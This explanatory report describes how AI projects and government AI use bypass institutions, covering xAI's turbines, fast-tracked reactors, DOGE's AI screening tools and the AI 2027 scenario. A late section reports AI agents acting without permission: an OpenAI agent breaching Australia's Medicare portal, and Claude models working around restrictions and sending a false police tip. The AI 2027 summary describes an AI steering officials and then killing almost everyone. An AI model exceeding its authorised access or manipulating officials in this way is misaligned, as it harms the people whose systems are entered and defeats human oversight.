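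Software could shorten the wait, because most grids have spare capacity except in the few hours of highest demand. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that American grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their annual consumption by an average of 0.25 percent. A data centre could do this by moving work elsewhere or switching to batteries for a few hours. The utility would still have to agree to connect it on those terms.

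### xAI's turbines in Memphis

In June 2024 the chamber of commerce in Memphis, Tennessee, announced that Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, would build the "world's largest supercomputer" there. (SpaceX bought xAI in 2026 and now calls it SpaceXAI.) Soon after the announcement, xAI began installing gas turbines, which work much like jet engines and can arrive on trailers.

Residents noticed the turbines before officials said anything about them. The Southern Environmental Law Center, whose lawyers represent xAI's opponents, gives a timeline in *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. In August 2024 the county health department had no record of any permit. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines, but aerial photographs in April showed 35. The mayor said only 15 were running, but thermal images then showed more than 30 running.

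Hundreds of people attended a public meeting that month, and everyone who commented opposed the permit. In June the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, threatened to sue, and xAI removed the turbines that its application did not cover. The county approved the other 15 on 2 July 2025. Opponents appealed, but in December a local board dismissed the case as moot.

### Southaven, across the state line

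Two weeks after the county's approval, an affiliate of xAI bought a former power station in Southaven, Mississippi, to supply a second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2. That month, Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that its turbines would not need an air permit. The regulator considered them "mobile" because they sat on trailers and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months (Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

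| Date | Temporary turbines at Southaven | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | None yet | The state regulator says they need no permit |
| December 2025 | 27 | No change |
| May 2026 | 46 | The state has permitted 41 permanent turbines, and the NAACP is suing over the temporary ones |
| July 2026 | 69 | xAI agrees to remove all the temporary turbines within a year |

The December figure comes from the complaint the NAACP (2026) filed in April. Canary Media's *Elon Musk’s xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers* reports that the state gave the May figure after xAI's opponents had counted 33. By July the plant could generate about 1,775 megawatts, making it one of the largest in Mississippi.

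The Environmental Protection Agency said in January 2026 that even portable turbines require permits. Five days later, xAI applied to install the 41 permanent turbines. Hundreds of residents came to a hearing in February, and nobody spoke in the company's favour. The state approved the application on 10 March, 55 days after xAI submitted it. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* describes a woman with asthma who emptied her family's old home across the street from the turbines and gave up her plan to retire there.

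The NAACP alleges in its lawsuit that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a major cause of smog. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that cutting off power to Colossus 2 would threaten national security. A Pentagon official declared that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. On 19 October 2026, the court refused to dismiss the suit. On 30 October, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the turbines do not count as mobile sources under the federal rules, despite what the state had told xAI. The case continues.

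So far the project has slowed very little. xAI must remove the 69 temporary turbines by July 2027, and had switched off 11 by the end of August (Bennett, 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*). In November a state board upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). Musk expected two more data centres at the site to start work by the end of the year.

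Fines would not necessarily have changed the company's plans. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the first 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum fine for a full year would be about $1.2 billion. Those turbines can generate 495 megawatts, which at Cleanview's rate could bring in $5 billion to $6 billion in revenue a year. Profit would be lower, and a judge can also order a plant to close, but a company that expected only a fine might still choose not to wait.

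A separate penalty would cost xAI even less. Mississippi alleges that the company started building its Southaven data centre facilities without the necessary water permits, and SpaceX has told investors that the fines could reach $6.1 million (Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026)). A data centre using all 1,775 megawatts would earn that much in about three hours.

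xAI went around the grid and, for a time, the permit process. Like Doctronic in Utah, it had help from part of the government. It did not need advanced AI to do this. It needed money, a supply of gas and a regulator willing to call a power station mobile. Residents' opposition did not stop it, although public consent may be harder to get elsewhere. Harress (2026), in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*, reports that voters across the United States overwhelmingly rejected data centre projects in the November elections.

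### What the nuclear regulator checks

Some companies see gas as a way to start earlier and add nuclear power later. *Blue Energy, GE Vernova Advance 'Gas Bridge' Model to Unlock Nuclear Finance* (Sonal Patel, 2026) describes one such plan for AI data centres. But a company that builds a commercial reactor in the United States needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), even if the reactor is on a trailer.

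The NRC's staff check whether an earthquake or flood could damage the plant, how the fuel would stay cool if the pumps lost power, and how much radiation could escape in an accident. They also assess the plant's effects on the environment. Before the reactor starts, they examine the final design, the operators' training and the plans for emergencies and security. A developer can apply first for a construction permit and later for an operating licence, or apply for both at once.

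This has often taken years. NuScale applied at the end of 2016 for certification of its small reactor design, and the staff finished their safety review in August 2020. The company said preparing the application had cost more than $500 million and taken over two million hours of work. The application ran to about 12,000 pages.

More recent reviews have been faster. X-energy, a reactor company that Amazon backs, applied in March 2025 to build four reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas and received approval about 20 months later, in November 2026 (Udinmwen (2026), in *US regulators authorize four modular reactors at an industrial site*). A critic objected that this meant "pushing consideration of critical safety questions to a later date". A construction permit does leave some questions until later, because the company still needs an operating licence. That saves time at the start, but a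 serious problem will be more expensive to fix if it emerges after construction has begun.

Another Amazon-backed project, in Washington State, had not applied for a permit by the end of November, according to Voltgrid News' *Energy Northwest Cascade SMR* (2026). The United States does not yet have a commercially operating small modular reactor, a type that companies hope to make largely in factories.

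### The Energy Department's route

President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear energy on 23 May 2025. One gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor. Another gave the Department of Energy until 4 July 2026 to bring at least three test reactors to criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself.

The department chose ten companies, which had to provide their own money and sites but did not need an NRC licence (American Nuclear Society's *DOE fast tracks test reactor projects* (2025)). The department authorised the reactors itself. POWER Magazine's *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality* describes the main steps: officials approve a preliminary safety analysis, then a final one, then check that the staff, equipment and procedures are ready.

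The programme beat its target. Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 reached criticality in early June 2026, about four months after the company announced approval of its preliminary safety analysis. Reactors from Valar Atomics and Deployable Energy followed, and Aalo Atomics' reactor became the fourth on 4 July itself. Aalo had broken ground eight months earlier, according to the Department of Energy (2026). A fifth reactor, built by Oklo on private land in Texas, reached criticality by early August (Sonal Patel, 2026, *Oklo’s Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality*).

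Supporters such as Kincer and Houghtalen (2026), of the energy group ClearPath, argue that government-assisted programmes led by private companies are the fastest way to get from design to demonstration. The results do show that much of the usual delay was avoidable, as it was for Covid-19 vaccines. In both cases, a government had changed its procedures and set a deadline.

A test reactor is much easier to approve than a power station. Antares's Mark-0 ran at "zero power", with no measurable output, and had no equipment for removing heat or generating electricity. Such an experiment can confirm that the physics and controls work, but it can't show whether the reactor would stay cool if a pump failed after months at full power, which is a large part of what the NRC wants to know. Antares plans to produce electricity in 2027 and supply military bases in 2028. *Trump DOE hits its target on small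 nuclear reactors* (Acharya and Tamborrino, 2026) reports that experts think it could take years for small reactors to supply a meaningful amount of electricity.

Critics also question the department's independence. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Department of Energy now does both for these test reactors. NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had rewritten its safety rules for the programme without telling the public, cutting hundreds of pages, and shared the new rules with the companies. Outside experts could not check what the department had removed, though shorter rules do not necessarily make a reactor more dangerous.

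Even with the separate route, most companies that want to sell power to data centres still need NRC approval. The executive orders direct the NRC to speed up its review of designs that the Energy Department has already tested. The time saved will depend on how much of the department's safety work the NRC accepts rather than repeats.

### AI that drafts the application

Moving from the Energy Department's route to the NRC's means rewriting a safety analysis to fit the NRC's rules, and AI can already do some of this. In early 2026 the department reported a trial in which a tool from the company Everstar took one day to turn a safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into a 208-page document for an NRC application. The department said this would normally take a team four to six weeks.

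Microsoft makes a larger claim for its own software, saying that Aalo used it to cut permitting time by 92 percent. Both figures come from organisations that want the tools to succeed, and neither measures how long the NRC takes to rule on an AI-written document.

Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, in *Fission for Algorithms* (AI Now Institute, 2025), object to treating a licence as paperwork, because engineers discover faults while working out and defending a safety case. If AI produces a convincing draft before anyone has done that thinking, the faults may stay in the design. A wrong temperature limit in one chapter can also affect many later calculations, and a reviewer may struggle to spot it among thousands of fluent pages.

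A good AI system could also help find such errors by comparing every number in an application with the calculation behind it. This would be a strong reason for the NRC to use AI. The agency would still need engineers who could tell when the AI was wrong.

### How much time could drafting save?

The table shows an invented but fairly typical schedule for a small commercial reactor. In this example, the company spends eight months writing its application, and the NRC spends three of its 18 months waiting for the company's written answers. AI cuts both periods by 92 percent, the reduction Microsoft claims for Aalo.

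| Step | Months without AI | Months with AI drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering and safety analysis | 16 | 16 |
| Writing the application | 8 | 0.6 |
| NRC review | 18 | 15.2 |
| Construction | 48 | 48 |
| Loading fuel and testing | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 102 | about 92 |

AI drafting saves about ten months, or 10 percent of the total time. If construction took ten years, as it did for the first of the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the saving would be 6 percent. The saving would also shrink if the company prepared its site while the NRC was still reviewing the application.

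More capable AI might also do the engineering. But even if it did all the analysis and writing instantly, and the government abolished the review, the project would still take 60 months, which is only 1.7 times as fast. To do much better, the company would have to build and test the plant faster. Oklo finished most of the construction of its small test reactor in 229 days, so construction does not always have to take four years. But that reactor makes isotopes and does not have to run a turbine for decades.

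Fuel supply could delay the project even if everything else went well. Many of the new designs need uranium in which the isotope that splits easily makes up as much as 20 percent, instead of the usual 4 percent or so. No American company yet produces this fuel on a commercial scale. A demonstration plant in Ohio has made about 920 kilograms, and Mark-0 alone needed up to 120. The government supplied Mark-0's uranium from scrap it already held, and Antares used a type of fuel particle that researchers had spent decades developing.

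The European company Urenco plans to open a plant in Britain in 2031 that could supply up to 30 advanced reactors. Another supplier, Orano, is seeking an NRC licence for a large enrichment plant in Tennessee. The target date for completing the licence review has slipped from April to June 2027. Voltgrid News' *Orano's Project IKE* (2026) notes that Orano would need a separate facility to make the more highly enriched fuel. A reactor company that finished its paperwork ten months early might spend that time waiting for fuel.

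### Shortages that affect every AI company

The IEA expects data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. Meeting all the extra demand would take 32 plants the size of xAI's in Southaven, running day and night, or more than 700 reactors of the kind X-energy plans to build in Texas.

A company can jump the queue by buying turbines that someone else would have used, but not every company can do this. The IEA's report also finds shortages of power equipment. Buyers of large gas turbines already wait several years, partly because the boom of around 2000 left manufacturers with too much capacity and made them cautious about building new factories. Memory and specialised chip packaging are also scarce, so a company with its own power station may still be short of computers.

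AI could help manufacturers redesign scarce parts or get more out of the factories they have, and robots might one day build new factories. In the meantime, AI companies have to compete for electrical transformers with one another and with the utilities that supply everyone else.

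## Government: AI used to cut procedure, and agents acting without permission

The US government got test reactors running quickly by changing its own procedures. In 2025 it also tried to get around procedure in much of the federal bureaucracy, often with AI. President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team to cut spending, staff and regulations, on the day he returned to office. Elon Musk led it for the first few months. Gwern Branwen had warned that employees can defeat a capable outsider by withholding data, but DOGE had the president's support and could usually get the passwords it needed.

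### Veterans' contracts

In February 2025 Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, had about 76,000 contracts. DOGE sent it a software engineer, Sahil Lavingia, who started on 17 March and wrote an AI screening tool the next day. ProPublica obtained the code, which worked like this:

1. The program gave an OpenAI language model the first 10,000 characters of a contract, or about 2,500 words.
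2. The model picked out details such as the contract's number and value.
3. The model read the same opening pages again and decided whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel it. Its instructions were to spare direct patient care and to flag work that VA staff could do themselves.
4. Lavingia gave VA employees the list, with the munchable contracts at the top.

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica found that it had flagged internet service for VA offices as too far removed from patient care. It also flagged the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, after finding no details of the contract.

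Nobody has published an overall error rate. Calculating one would require deciding which contracts the hospitals really needed, which the instructions never defined. The tool's effect is also unclear. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, and ProPublica matched at least two dozen of them to the tool's list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. ProPublica reports that Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee later counted 655 cancellations and found significant errors in the VA's own lists.

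Lavingia and the VA both said that people reviewed every contract before anyone cancelled it, and Lavingia said VA staff had corrected the wrong values. But employees sometimes had little time to defend a contract. Before Lavingia arrived, one employee had only a few hours, and an internal email limited each justification to 255 characters. That is enough to correct a price, but not to explain why a hospital depends on a laboratory service.

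A better model would have avoided many of the mistakes. Even in 2025, newer models could read more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia had to use an older one that the VA already had under contract. A more capable AI might also have detected that the plan made little sense. The tool flagged more than 500 contracts on the grounds that VA staff could easily take over the work, but a hiring freeze kept the VA from hiring anyone to do it.

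### The humanities grants

In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) calls this the largest mass termination in the agency's history. DOGE staff had used ChatGPT to decide which projects related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), according to Kornfield's *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*. The Miami Herald reports that a DOGE employee testified he had never defined DEI for ChatGPT. The projects labelled as DEI included an anthology of stories by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union.

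Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in May 2026 that the cancellations were unconstitutional because the government had singled out grants for the views they expressed. She also ruled that DOGE had no authority to end the grants. Government lawyers had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. McMahon answered that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument", as Collins (2026) reports in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*.

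More accurate AI would not have made the cancellations constitutional, because the policy itself was unconstitutional. With a model that identified DEI projects perfectly, the government would have applied that policy more thoroughly.

DOGE made the cuts within weeks. The court ruled against them 13 months later, and its order did not require the agency to pay the grants immediately. A scholar who had given up a project by then gained little from winning, so going around the law can succeed in practice even when a court later rules against it.

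DOGE had more success in court in a dispute over access to data. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let DOGE staff use Social Security records while a lawsuit continued (Whitehurst, *Supreme Court allows DOGE team to access Social Security systems*, 2025). In April 2026 a federal appeals court removed a lower court's limits on that access because the challengers had not shown that they were likely to suffer irreparable harm without the limits (Bloomberg Government, *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal*, 2026). Neither decision settled whether the access was lawful.

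### Why agencies must give reasons

Repealing a regulation takes longer than cancelling a contract. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to issue or repeal a regulation must normally publish its proposal, let the public comment, consider the comments and explain its decision. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because the agency had not properly explained why it was giving up on airbags.

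Two purposes of the law are to control unelected officials and to collect information, since a small hospital may know about an effect of a rule that nobody in Washington has thought of. *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) adopts a standard account of accountability that fits these duties well. Under this account, people can see how an institution reached its decision, the institution must defend the decision to someone, and that person or body can impose consequences.

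DOGE planned to use an AI tool to analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and find roughly 100,000 to eliminate by January 2026, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations*. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* reports that the tool had already helped make decisions on 1,083 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks, but that it sometimes got the law wrong.

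FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes DOGE's presentation to the Department of Housing and Urban Development about SweetREX, a tool that recommended keeping, deleting or partly deleting each rule. Lawyers would then review the suggestions, and staff would make the final decision. But the instructions made elimination the default, and employees who wanted to keep a rule had to enter their reasons in a spreadsheet, even though the law requires the agency to justify a repeal.

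### Could AI do the procedure faster?

DOGE said SweetREX would cut the time it takes to make rules by at least 90 percent. It estimated that the tool could review more than 100,000 public comments in 2.4 hours, compared with 36 hours for people. To finish in 36 hours, people would have to spend about 1.3 seconds on each comment, which is possible only if nearly all are copies of the same letter. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the work often took weeks. If so, DOGE underestimated the work, but AI could also save more time than DOGE claimed.

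Suppose a repeal takes 12 months. Officials spend four months drafting and analysing it, the public has two to comment, officials spend four answering the comments, and other parts of the government take two to approve the result. If AI cuts the officials' eight months of work by 90 percent, to 0.8 months, the whole process takes 4.8 months and is 2.5 times as fast. Cutting the total by 90 percent would leave 1.2 months, which is less than the two months the public has to comment.

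The public would also struggle to keep up with 100,000 repeals in a year, or about 400 every working day. Charities and businesses could use AI to find the proposals that affect them and draft replies, but some people would use it to produce fake comments. In 2017, before today's chatbots, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments about its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Agencies have to respond to the important points, not to the number of comments, so an AI that found the 30 new arguments in a million letters would be very useful.

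An agency could therefore use AI to meet its legal duties much faster, as long as public comments could still change its decision. If officials have already decided to repeal a rule, using AI to write a polite answer to every objection only makes the procedure look better.

SweetREX's documents also told the model to apply a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright*, when judging whether rules complied with the law. The former Labor Department employee thought a language model could not make such judgements. Today's models are much better at legal reasoning, but *Loper Bright* requires courts to decide for themselves what a statute means, so a judge would not have to accept the AI's reading, however good it was.

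FedScoop found no evidence that the housing department had rescinded any rule because of SweetREX. The department did not list the tool in its inventory of AI systems. DOGE's January 2026 deadline passed with most federal regulations still in force. The administration had also tried to avoid public comment without using AI. In April 2025, Trump told agencies to repeal regulations they considered unlawful without asking for comments, under an exception that allows this for good cause.

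### Social Security's old code

The Social Security Administration pays pensions and disability benefits to nearly 70 million Americans. Its core software dates from the early 1980s, according to *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* (Hager, 2025). When DOGE arrived in February 2025, officials taped a 20-foot diagram of the agency's systems to an office wall for the new team. Some officials welcomed the team, including one who had spent 29 years trying to use technology in ways the agency never got around to.

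In March, WIRED's *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Codebase in Months* reported that DOGE wanted to move all the Social Security Administration's systems off COBOL, a programming language from around 1960, within a few months. The agency had begun a similar move in 2017, expecting it to take five years, but stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. heise online's *DOGE apparently wants to replace COBOL at the US Social Security Fund* reported that DOGE wanted to use AI to translate the code, which runs to about 60 million lines. Senators Warren and Wyden warned that a rushed job could lose data, open the system to hackers and disrupt payments.

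The danger had not materialised by September, because DOGE had not carried out the overhaul. According to Hager, the team preferred quick wins and spent much of its time looking for fraud. Several members stayed at the agency, some as its top technology officials.

AI is now much better at this kind of translation. Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test*, reports that OpenAI's newest models mostly passed its tests that October. It is harder to make sure the new program behaves exactly like the old one. Forty-year-old benefits software contains many special cases, such as how to round a widow's pension when her husband worked partly abroad, and some of them may not be recorded anywhere else.

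The agency could run both programs on the same records, compare every payment and investigate the differences. AI could do much of this, and the agency could replay old data rather than wait a year to see how the new program handled the annual increase in benefits. The testing would need to be very thorough, because an error affecting one person in a thousand would give about 70,000 people the wrong amount. Someone would also have to decide whether to copy the old program's mistakes or correct them, and correcting them might mean cutting some pensions. With today's models, a safe replacement could plausibly take much less than five years, though probably more than a few months.

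### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. Diella began as an assistant on the government's website, where it helped people get official documents. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions about public contracts and free them of corruption.

Under Albania's constitution, only someone eligible to sit in parliament can become a minister, so a minister must be an adult citizen. The president's decree therefore made Rama responsible for creating and running a virtual minister, rather than appointing Diella. As a result, Diella has no legal power of its own, and a company that loses a contract would have to challenge the human officials behind the decision.

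Giving the final decision to an AI, which has no use for a bribe, may not end corruption, because the people who choose its data and write its instructions can still take bribes. In December 2025 prosecutors had the head of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging contracts.

### Agents that no official had authorised

DOGE's staff could cite a president's order, but in 2026 AI agents got into government systems without permission from anyone in government. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the best-known case, in which an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The breach happened in June, but the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident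 "completely unacceptable", and the government began planning tighter rules for AI.

Anthropic disclosed similar behaviour on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little police time, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

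Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The European Commission asked both companies how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3 percent of 2025 revenue would be $138 million. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, and that exemption might cover these tests.

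The officials objected mainly to the lack of permission and to learning about the incidents months later. Perplexity could say that its shopping agent had the customer's consent, but no patient had asked an agent to enter the Medicare portal. The incidents also made AI slower to use in one respect, because Anthropic's agents lost access they had before. But both companies kept selling agents, and the governments had not yet turned most of their plans into law. A breach that exposed millions of health records would probably have brought a much harsher response.

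### Do people accept decisions made by AI?

In 2021 IE University in Spain published a survey of 2,769 people in 11 countries that asked about giving some seats in parliament to an algorithm. In Europe, 51 percent of respondents were in favour. Support was 66 percent in Spain, while 69 percent of respondents in Britain were against. The answers may reflect feelings about politicians more than views on algorithms.

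Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, randomly assigned 572 people to read about one of three ways for the European Union to make decisions: politicians alone, AI alone, or politicians and AI together. Participants considered decisions by AI alone the least legitimate. They rated joint decisions about as highly as those by politicians alone for process and results, but thought joint decisions gave citizens less say.

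In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia asked Americans to judge the fairness of imagined court cases. On average, participants rated human judges as fairer than AI judges. They rated an AI judge as fairer if it held a hearing or explained its decision in a way people could understand, and these changes could make up for much of the difference. The Administrative Procedure Act also requires reasons and a hearing, so an agency that used AI to skip them would give up two things that make AI decisions more acceptable.

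People are also more willing to use an algorithm when they have some control over its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to forecast students' test scores with the help of an imperfect statistical model. In one experiment, fewer than half chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but about 70 percent did when they could adjust each forecast, even by only two points.

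Most of these people had nothing at stake in an official decision, and they answered when AI was much less capable and familiar than it is now. Someone who has just lost a disability benefit might be much less forgiving than someone reading about an imaginary case, and someone who has used a chatbot every day for three years might be more trusting.

### Uber and the case for results

David Krueger, who cites Uber in *The real AI deploys itself*, would expect attitudes to change once AI delivered results. Uber's history partly supports him. California regulators ordered the company to stop in 2010, soon after it started carrying passengers in San Francisco, but it kept operating, and in 2013 the state created a new legal category for such services. In 2015 New York's mayor dropped a plan to limit Uber's growth after the company campaigned against it. When London's transport authority refused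 to renew Uber's licence in 2017, more than 800,000 people signed a petition supporting the company.

Opinion on driverless taxis has moved in the same direction. Polls by GrowSF, a San Francisco political group that favours the taxis, found that support rose from under half of the city's voters in 2023 to about two thirds in 2025, when many voters were seeing the cars every day.

Customers' support kept Uber in business, but governments and courts still imposed conditions on it. Uber left Denmark in 2017 after a new law required taxi meters. New York limited the number of ride-hailing cars in 2018. In 2021 Britain's Supreme Court ruled that Uber's drivers were entitled to the minimum wage and holiday pay.

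Philosophers have debated whether good results are enough to give someone authority. Rost cites David Estlund, who calls it a fallacy to infer that someone should be the boss because they are an expert. The best doctor in town, for example, has no right to order the neighbours to exercise. Joseph Raz's theory, which is closer to Krueger's view, holds that an authority is legitimate if following its orders helps people do what they already have good reason to do. People don't need to understand the authority's reasoning as long as they can judge its record for themselves.

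Someone refused a benefit usually can't tell whether the refusal was right and has no rival agency to go to, whereas an Uber passenger can easily see whether the car arrived. A government could still begin where people can see the advantage. The VA receives over two million disability claims a year and takes an average of 130 days to decide one. In March 2025 a pilot project was deciding 3 percent of recent claims in less than 30 days, and a senior VA official wanted to raise that to 30 percent, or about 600,000 claims a year.

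If AI approved the clear cases and sent the rest to human staff, most veterans would probably not mind that no person had read their file. Nobody would lose a benefit because of a machine's decision alone, although taxpayers would pay for any claims it wrongly approved. The VA could check a random sample of approvals to estimate how many were wrong.

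## A superintelligence acting outside existing institutions

If the Department of Veterans Affairs let AI approve disability claims and the results were bad, the department could take the work back. Some writers expect a superintelligence that governments could not overrule, or would find too useful to overrule. It could build its own economy alongside hospitals, utilities and ministries instead of having to fit itself into them one at a time.

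In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of how this might happen. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, collected comments from more than 100 people, and wrote a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival. The story has two endings, and the table follows the one in which both companies keep racing.

| Date in the story | Event |
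|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI makes OpenBrain's progress in algorithms 1.5 times as fast |
| March 2027 | AI can do all the company's coding, and progress is 4 times as fast |
| September 2027 | AI is better than any human at AI research, and progress is 50 times as fast |
| December 2027 | A superintelligence advises senior American officials |
| 2028 | The United States and China set up special economic zones for robot factories |
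| End of 2028 | The zones make a million robots a month |
| Mid-2030 | The AI kills almost everyone |

### From AI research to superintelligence

The first part of the AI 2027 story takes place almost entirely inside one company. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explains why in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. In the story, AI avoids a shortage of computers by finding better algorithms for the ones the company already has. By the end of 2027 there is a data centre full of superintelligences in a world that has otherwise hardly changed. Sceptics instead expect a shortage of computers to slow AI research, and factories and regulations to slow automation. AI and the economy would then improve together over decades, giving institutions time to adjust.

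The story does allow for bottlenecks. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working 30 times as fast as a person. This speeds up progress in algorithms only fourfold, largely because experiments need scarce computing power.

Progress could also slow. Suppose the first AI researchers make their successors twice as good, but those successors manage only a 50 percent improvement, and the next generation even less. Progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the results. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought use past gains in software to estimate a roughly even chance of such sustained acceleration.

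### Officials who come to rely on it

OpenBrain's AI next becomes an adviser to members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals. Its advice is better and faster than anyone else's, and within months they would struggle to work without it. It also steers them, mostly by ordinary lobbying and trading favours.

For the story to work, only the AI labs, the government and the armed forces have to adopt AI early, because a superintelligence could then help remove the obstacles that slow everyone else. In support, the AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI at least several times a week. It also cites $800 million in contracts that the Defense Department signed with four AI companies in the summer of 2025, more than a year before such contracts are signed in the story.

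These figures show that governments are willing to buy AI, but they are much weaker evidence about whether officials would let it decide policy. Even in the story, military procurement slows the Pentagon's early use of AI.

### Special economic zones

In 2028 both governments set aside land for factories and laboratories, waive the usual rules there and let AI plan production. People who have lost their jobs elsewhere move in for the high pay. The AI gives them step-by-step instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses, because its factory designs are far ahead of anything they know.

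A government that feared China would find it hard to put this off. Alexander suggests that full automation might let an economy grow by 50 percent a year and a half-hearted version by 25 percent. After three years, the faster economy would be 73 percent larger than a rival that started at the same size. He expects investors to supply the money just as readily. In 2025, OpenAI was already worth more than all American carmakers except Tesla combined, so an AI company could buy factories. The first zones might cover a few blocks of Detroit, and later ones could be in a desert.

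The precedent is the Second World War, when the United States converted most of its civilian industry to war production within a few years. The government asked Ford to build a bomber factory at Willow Run in Michigan, and three years later the plant was producing a bomber every hour. The project had nearly unlimited money and official support, and it could draw on Ford's existing factories and staff. Kokotajlo's group thinks a superintelligence could manage a similar conversion in one year. Alexander says he is sceptical, though he has only general doubts to set against the others' research.

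Willow Run is a mixed precedent. Its early delays earned it the nickname "Will It Run". Many workers left because they could not find housing nearby, and the air force kept changing the design. A superintelligence might produce a design that needed fewer changes, but it would still have to house the workers until robots could replace them.

Existing institutions continue to operate outside the zones. In the story's 2028, new medicines appear every week and go through the Food and Drug Administration faster than ever, but still "excruciatingly" slowly. In The Star's column about the forecast, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Kokotajlo imagines a good outcome in which most people live much as they do now while robot factories in nearby zones make everything they need. A hospital there might have the same wards, rules and committees as today but get its scanners almost free.

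### How the forecast has moved

When the group published the story, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. They never said that all of the story's events would happen in 2027. They have since moved their estimates both earlier and later.

At first they pushed their timelines back. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to code on its own in the early 2030s and to reach superintelligence in 2034. The next month, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They later raised that estimate to about 75 percent.

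The dates came forward again in April, when Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that progress in coding had been faster than they expected. Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

A larger change came in November. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the story. All of them now expect that, unless there is a deliberate slowdown, an AI in 2027 will be able to replace a company's entire human research staff. They put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar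 work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

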